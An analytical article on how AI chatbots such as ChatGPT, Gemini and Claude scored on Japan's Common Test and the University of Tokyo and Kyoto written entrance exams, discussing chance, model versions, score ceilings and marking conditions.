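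LifePrompt's two earliest runs, in July 2023 and January 2024, used different exams but may both have tested GPT-4. If so, the difference between the scores would have shown how much a result can change when only the questions do, but the July score is missing.

Yano (2025) gave GPT-4 and o1 the same 15 questions from Japan's medical licensing exam. GPT-4 got 12 right and o1 got all 15. If the models were equally good, there would be a one in eight chance of o1 getting all three of the questions on which they differed. The result is therefore only weak evidence that reasoning models are better at exam questions. A full Common Test has several hundred answers, so a similar comparison on it would be much more precise.

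### How much depends on chance

A post on OpenAI's user forum, *Japanese Language Proficiency Test (JLPT) and o1*, gives a small example of a model's answers varying between attempts. One user gave two versions of o1 the same sentence-ordering question from a Japanese test for foreign learners, five times each. The ordinary version was right three times, and the more expensive o1 pro mode was right all five times. Someone who tried the ordinary version only once could have concluded either that it was able to solve the question or that it wasn't.

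Chance has an especially large effect on full marks, because a single mistake is enough to lose them. A model with a 99% chance of getting each of 30 independent questions right has about a 74% chance of getting them all right. If its chance on each question is 97%, that falls to about 40%.

The 2025 geography paper had 30 answers and the basic physics paper had 15, according to Ishii. The next table assumes 11 subjects with 30 questions each and four short science papers with 15 each, though the number of questions varies more in the real papers.

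| Chance of getting each question right | Full marks on 30 questions | Full marks on 15 questions | Expected number of full marks in 15 subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 74% | 86% | 11.6 |
| 98% | 55% | 74% | 9.0 |
| 97% | 40% | 63% | 6.9 |
| 91% | 6% | 24% | 1.6 |

ChatGPT got full marks in nine subjects. A model with a 98% chance of getting each question right would also average nine, but it could easily get seven or eleven in a single run. If LifePrompt ran each paper only once, ChatGPT's count could easily have been two higher or lower by chance.

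The jump from no full marks to nine also makes the improvement since 2025 look more sudden than it was. In the table, a rise of only six points, from 91% to 97% per question, increases the expected number of full marks from fewer than two to about seven.

The real calculation is more complicated, partly because a model is not equally good at every subject. ChatGPT averaged 96.9, and if mistakes had been equally likely in every subject, it would have got about seven full marks. It got nine because its mistakes were concentrated in subjects such as Japanese and geography, leaving very few in the others.

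Second, questions are not always independent, especially in mathematics. Suppose the 30 questions formed ten groups of three, and the model always got all three questions in a group right or all three wrong. At 97% accuracy, it would then get full marks about 74% of the time instead of 40%, because it would need only ten successes in a row instead of 30.

The overall average is much steadier than the number of full marks. Under the same assumptions, chance would typically move a 15-subject average of 97 by about one point up or down. ChatGPT's 5.5-point lead over Gemini is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. A half-point lead would mean very little without repeated runs.

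### A second tester's mathematics result

In a separate run described by Toyo Keizai Online, a University of Tokyo graduate student gave ChatGPT-5.2 mathematics questions from the same January exam. The model fell short of full marks, though it had full marks on both mathematics papers in LifePrompt's run.

The two results don't contradict each other. The 2025 mathematics papers together required close to 90 separately marked answers. A model that got each one right 99% of the time would get full marks in both papers on about 42% of attempts. If two testers each ran that model once, about half the time one would record full marks and the other would not. Linked questions would change these figures somewhat, but a single disagreement would still be unsurprising.

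The conditions may have differed as well. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in several versions, and the label "ChatGPT-5.2" is less specific than LifePrompt's "GPT-5.2 Thinking" about which one was tested. Other undocumented settings could have changed an answer or two.

The student's run is still useful because it weakens LifePrompt's full marks as evidence that ChatGPT never fails at Common Test mathematics. The results are consistent with a model that answers almost every question correctly but occasionally makes a mistake. They can't show whether its accuracy per question is closer to 98% or 99.9%.

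Toyo Keizai Online also compares OpenAI's models on AIME, the American mathematics contest, with scores of 87.3% for a model from January 2025, 94.0% for one from November and 100% for GPT-5.2 Thinking in December. This series has the same weakness as LifePrompt's, because the 2025 contest took place in February and the January model's launch score therefore almost certainly came from the 2024 contest. The 94.0% must be an average over several attempts, since a single attempt at 30 questions would need 28.2 correct answers to produce it. Such an average is a better basis for comparison than a single run.

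An easy problem can also reveal a gap that a good exam score hides. In *ChatGPT gets an easy math problem wrong (I got it right)* (2026), a blogger asked ChatGPT for every solution to

ABCDE + BCDE + CDE + DE + E = 20320,

where each letter is a digit, A is not zero and letters may share a digit. One solution is 14754, since 14754 + 4754 + 754 + 54 + 4 = 20320. There are seven in all, and the blogger found them by hand, but ChatGPT missed some. This happened about a month after LifePrompt published its full marks. One conversation is not a measure of ability, but the task differs from most exam questions in a relevant way. Nothing in it indicates how many answers to look for, while a Common Test question provides options or a fixed number of boxes.

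### Which ChatGPT?

Korea Times reporter Jung's November 2026 test of AI services on South Korea's university entrance exam shows how little a reader can learn from the name "ChatGPT". The test included all 28 English reading questions and 46 mathematics questions, but not English listening. The mathematics questions covered the common section and all three electives, although an applicant takes only one.

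| Service | English reading | Mathematics | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, paid | 28 of 28 | 46 of 46 | Nothing |
| Perplexity, an AI search service, free version | 27 of 28 | 44 of 46 | One wrong answer, two questions left blank |
| ChatGPT, free version | 28 of 28 | 32 of 46 | Two wrong answers, 12 marked as unconfirmed |

In Jung's test, free ChatGPT scored about 70% in mathematics, ten months after a headline announced that ChatGPT had earned full marks in the subject. Both reports can be accurate, because the January test used a named reasoning model and Jung used whichever version OpenAI offered for free. The exams also differed, so the gap in scores does not measure the difference between the two versions.

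The 70% score depends on how the tester treats missing answers. Free ChatGPT answered 34 of the 46 questions and got 32 of those 34 right, or 94%. An applicant would have guessed on the other 12 if the exam had no penalty for wrong answers. If Jung had required an answer to every question, the score could have been anywhere from 32 to 44 out of 46.

The differences in settings and tools that Jung warned about may have favoured Claude. Jung set Claude's effort level to "High". By Claude's own account, the formulas in the PDF came through as garbled text, so it converted the pages to images and read those. It also reported using Python code to list every possibility in two probability questions and check its answers. Perplexity left two questions blank because it could not reliably read a chart and a graph from a PDF.

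A fair test of the models alone would give each one the same clean page images, the same access to code and a similar amount of time. If the aim were to compare the products, each could keep its own tools, but all would have to be paid versions.

Even a version number can cover several models. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 Pro scored 93.2% and GPT-5.2 Thinking 92.4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The gap is equivalent to one or two questions. Readers therefore need at least the full model name, the settings and the date to compare a headline score for "ChatGPT" with another score.

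### Why scores near 100 stop being useful

ChatGPT's average in LifePrompt's 2026 test was only 3.1 points below the maximum. It got full marks in nine subjects, so later models can score higher only in the other six.

The maximum score already limits comparisons between current models. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all got full marks in Mathematics I and A, so their scores on that paper don't show whether one is much better at mathematics than the others.

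Percentages also understate real differences near the top. The score rose from 66% to 91% in the first year and from 91% to 97% in the second, so the second rise was only a quarter as large in points. On the scale from item response theory, the gains were about 1.6 and 1.2 units, which makes the second about three quarters as large as the first. Similarly, the share of marks lost fell by almost three quarters in the first year and by about two thirds in the second. The smaller rise in points therefore does not mean that progress had nearly stopped.

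A further gain of one unit would raise a model's score from 97% to about 99%, and another would raise it to between 99.5% and 99.6%. That second gain is only about 7 marks out of 1,000, or roughly two questions. At that level, one misread label or one unlucky attempt can reverse the order of two models.

A harder exam would help only for a while. In July 2026, models from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu each scored 100% at the world's most prestigious mathematics contest, according to Japan Today's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest*. Those scores can't show which model is better either.

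Running each model on the same exam many times would recover some of the lost information. A model that gets each question right 99% of the time and one that does so 99.9% of the time could both get full marks on a single 30-question paper. Over 100 attempts, the first would get full marks about 74 times and the second about 97 times.

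## What do the written exams of Tokyo and Kyoto add?

The second-stage exams test whether a model can both reach the right answer and write out an argument. In 2026 GPT-5.2 Thinking outscored every successful applicant to Tokyo and Kyoto universities. It earned full marks in mathematics but only 15 out of 60 on Tokyo's world history paper.

### What a mark sheet cannot test

A correct answer on the Common Test earns its marks no matter how the applicant found it. Suppose a question asks for the largest number that divides n³ − n for every whole number n. An applicant could try n = 2, 3 and 4, get 6, 24 and 60, and enter 6. The answer is right, but those three cases don't prove that 6 divides n³ − n for every n.

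A written exam can require the proof. The expression n³ − n equals (n − 1)n(n + 1), the product of three consecutive whole numbers. At least one of them is even and one is a multiple of 3, so 6 always divides the product. No larger number works, because n = 2 gives 6. An applicant who wrote only the three trial cases would lose most of the marks.

Essay questions also test how well applicants choose what to leave out. A made-up question might ask them to explain, in 90 Japanese characters (one or two sentences), how American silver changed taxation in China. A good answer would say that Chinese merchants sold silk to the Spanish for silver, and that enough silver reached China for the government to collect taxes in it. An answer about Columbus and the mines of Bolivia could be entirely accurate and still get very few marks.

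### A failure in 2024 and a narrow pass in 2025

The University of Tokyo admits applicants to six programmes, three in the human sciences and three in the natural sciences. GPT-4 scored below the pass mark for all six in 2024.

OpenAI's o1 passed the University of Tokyo exam the next year. It scored 374 out of 550, and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 369. The pass mark was 368.7 for Natural Sciences III, the programme that leads to medicine and the hardest to enter. Yutaka Matsuo, a University of Tokyo professor, summarised Nikkei's report in *Latest Trends in AI and the Development of Its Ecosystem* (2025). Nikkei ran the test with LifePrompt and Kawaijuku, so it was a partner in the Tokyo exam tests before it joined the Common Test one.

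These were very narrow passes. Successful applicants to Natural Sciences III averaged 395.3 that year and the best scored 473.1, according to the University of Tokyo's admission statistics (2025). DeepSeek's model passed by less than a point, so a slightly stricter marker could have failed it.

Mathematics was the main reason o1 did not score higher. On the paper for science applicants, o1 got only 38 marks out of 120, News On Japan reported in April 2026, citing the broadcaster TBS. Asia Business Daily attributes the low score to mistakes and missing steps in o1's written explanations.

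LifePrompt almost certainly used o1 for both exams. If so, the same model had done much better in Common Test mathematics two months earlier. It lost about 93 marks on the whole Common Test, so even if it lost them all in mathematics, it earned more than half of the 200 marks there, compared with less than a third on Tokyo's paper. Tokyo's problems are much harder, so having to write out solutions explains only part of this gap.

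### How the 2026 test worked

LifePrompt published the 2026 results on 27 April. It had scanned the question papers and entered them as images. Kawaijuku teachers marked the written answers. The Asia Business Daily's *ChatGPT Tops University of Tokyo Entrance Exam After Failing Two Years Ago* reports that ChatGPT had no access to web search.

LifePrompt then added ChatGPT's Common Test result, as the University of Tokyo does for applicants. The university converts the 1,000 Common Test marks to 110 points and adds up to 440 points from its own exam, for a total of 550. ChatGPT's 97% on the Common Test would have earned about 107 points, only nine more than a score of 89%, which Kawaijuku thought would give a Human Sciences I applicant an even chance.

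The totals below come from Kyodo News' *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities' entrance exams*.

| Exam | ChatGPT | Best successful applicant | ChatGPT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, natural sciences (out of 550) | 503 | 453, in Natural Sciences III | 50 |
| Tokyo, human sciences (out of 550) | 452 | 434, in Human Sciences III | 18 |
| Kyoto, Faculty of Medicine | 1,176 | 1,098 | 78 |
| Kyoto, Faculty of Law | 771 | 734 | 37 |

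The Common Test alone can't explain the 50-point lead in science. ChatGPT's Common Test result was worth at most 110 points, so it earned at least 393 of the 440 points on the written exam. The best applicant's Common Test score is unknown, but in 2025 applicants needed at least 770 marks to reach the written exam for Natural Sciences III. If the best applicant of 2026 scored exactly 770, they would have earned about 369 points on the written exam.

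The size of the lead also depends on who sat the exam and how hard it was. The best applicant to Natural Sciences III scored about 20 points more in 2025 than in 2026. ChatGPT's 503 beat the best 2026 score by 50 points and would have beaten the best 2025 score by 30.

A more serious difficulty is that the university's own examiners marked the applicants' answers, while teachers from the cram school Kawaijuku marked ChatGPT's. The teachers know the exam well, but they may have been more generous or stricter than the examiners. They would have had to give ChatGPT about 50 points too many to reverse the result in science, which is unlikely because so much of the total came from mathematics and science papers. In the human sciences, 18 points would be enough. That is about 4% of the written exam, and essays make up much more of it, so the claim that ChatGPT beat every human sciences applicant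 is much less certain.

### Full marks in mathematics, a quarter in world history

ChatGPT's score on Tokyo's mathematics paper for science applicants rose from 38 out of 120 to full marks in one year. Many people considered the 2026 paper difficult, according to Japan Forward's *ChatGPT Tops University of Tokyo Entrance Exams* (2026). ChatGPT also got full marks in Tokyo's mathematics paper for humanities applicants, both of Kyoto's mathematics papers and Kyoto's chemistry paper.

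Teachers who had marked the AI answers in both years told Nikkei that the written arguments were much better in 2026, and that ChatGPT's solutions in the mathematics exam for science applicants were far closer to model answers. This is stronger evidence of mathematical ability than full marks on the Common Test, because the teachers could read how ChatGPT got its results.

World history was the opposite extreme. The table sets ChatGPT's 2026 results on the Common Test beside its results on Tokyo's exam.

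| Subject | Common Test | Tokyo's written exam |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 100% on both papers | 100% on both papers |
| Chemistry | 100% | Over 90% |
| English | 96.5% | About 90% |
| Japanese history | 97% | Not reported |
| World history | At least about 90%, if included | 25% |

ChatGPT's lowest score in the 15 Common Test subjects was 90%, in Japanese. Those subjects probably included world history, in which case its world history score was at least 65 percentage points lower on Tokyo's written exam. Some of that gap comes from the difficulty of Tokyo's exam, on which strong applicants also lose marks. But ChatGPT's mathematics score did not fall on a harder written exam, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

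Human sciences applicants take two of the three papers in world history, Japanese history and geography. It is unclear which two LifePrompt counted. If it counted world history, that paper accounts for 45 of the 98 points ChatGPT lost in the human sciences total.

### What was wrong with the history answers

The markers thought that ChatGPT knew the history but connected it badly. Asia Business Daily reports that the logical links between facts were weak and that ChatGPT lost marks for exceeding the length limit. In its programme on the results, the paper adds that ChatGPT sometimes misunderstood what a question required. ChatGPT would lose far fewer marks this way on a mark sheet, where the options show what kind of answer is expected.

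Nagase, which runs the Toshin cram schools, found a similar fault in a separate test. It gave Tokyo's 2026 exam to three models on the days applicants sat it and described the results in *The Latest AI Passes the Natural Sciences III Level* (2026). Tokyo's Japanese history paper gives applicants historical sources and expects them to explain the period in the terms historians use, but the models tended only to summarise the sources.

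LifePrompt may be partly responsible for the length deductions. Tokyo often sets the length of an answer by the number of lines on the answer sheet, and Nagase converted this for the models at 30 characters a line. It is unclear from the press accounts whether LifePrompt did the same. If a model received only the question page, its input might not have included the length of a line. Even with a limit in characters, a language model can write too much, because it generates text in pieces of varying length and does not automatically count the characters.

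Some language models can score well on essays. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview got 80% on the same world history paper and 70% in Japanese history, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did best. VietNamNet's *ChatGPT Outscores Real Applicants in the Entrance Exam* reports that Gemini's human sciences total was about 460, higher than ChatGPT's. Yet Gemini had averaged more than five points less than ChatGPT on the Common Test. A company that looked only at the Common Test could pick the wrong model for written reports.

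Nagase's results show how much a ranking can depend on the test conditions. GPT-5.2 came last of the three models in Nagase's test in both humanities and science, although it scored over 80% in each. Nagase used newer versions of Claude and Gemini, entered the questions as text with images only for the figures, and marked the answers itself using its own scheme. Any of these differences could have changed the order. Like LifePrompt, Nagase has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells AI-based courses.

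The two tests differ on drawing as well. Nagase found that Claude could work out the formulas for one mathematics problem but could not draw the figure it required. The problem was apparently on the science paper, since all three models got full marks on the humanities one. Kawaijuku gave ChatGPT full marks on the science paper, so either ChatGPT drew the figure or the markers accepted a description of it.

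### Did the markers know they were reading a machine's answers?

The teachers probably knew they were marking AI answers. Some compared the 2026 AI answers with those of 2025, so those teachers knew at least by the time they commented. They may have marked unlabelled answers and learned the source afterwards, but none of the accounts describes this.

A marker who knows that a machine wrote an answer may judge it differently. One who is impressed by ChatGPT's mathematics might mentally fill in a missing step for which a pupil would lose a mark, and one who expects fluent but empty writing might mark an essay harshly. The risk is smaller in mathematics, where a gap in a proof is easier to identify.

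Gemini got 80% on the same paper, so general prejudice against AI essays can't explain the 25%. The markers could still have favoured one model over another if they knew which had written each answer. A better test would mix the AI answers with typed copies of pupils' answers, remove the names, and have two teachers mark each one separately. The difference between the two teachers' marks would also show how far to trust an 18-point lead.

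### Kurihara's objection and Endo's reading

Satoshi Kurihara, a Keio University professor who heads the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, thinks people and AI should not compete on the same terms. Kyodo News reports that Kurihara considers high marks natural for a system that is good at absorbing existing data, just as a calculator is faster at sums than a person. Kurihara believes people are still better at creating new value, and wants to rethink exams that focus on memory and calculation.

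Kurihara is right that beating the top applicant does not make ChatGPT equivalent to that person. But existing data alone doesn't explain the results well. GPT-4 was also trained on a vast amount of text, and it failed. ChatGPT's worst reported score was in world history, where stored knowledge should help a great deal. Its best results were in mathematics, where it had to build arguments for new problems, which a calculator can't do. The exams don't test the ability to create new value, so they provide no evidence on whether people are better at it.

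Endo's call for companies to plan 10 to 20 years ahead is based on how fast AI is improving. Asia News Network's *ChatGPT 'passes' U. of Tokyo's entrance exam with top score* (2026) reports that a LifePrompt official called that speed astounding. It also quotes the official as saying that ChatGPT was not close to passing "last year", but this must refer to 2024, since o1 passed in 2025.

Endo's advice to schools is more cautious than the claim that anyone can now use an AI of University of Tokyo standard. In the October 2025 slides, Endo urged schools to take basic education seriously, above all Japanese and mathematics. Endo wants pupils to learn to find the main point of a long text, express their own thinking clearly and not accept whatever an AI tells them. Endo expects that young people will have to direct AI systems without first spending years in junior jobs.

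The world history result supports this advice. An employee who asks ChatGPT for a historical analysis might get a page of accurate facts that do not answer the question, and would need those same reading and writing skills to notice.
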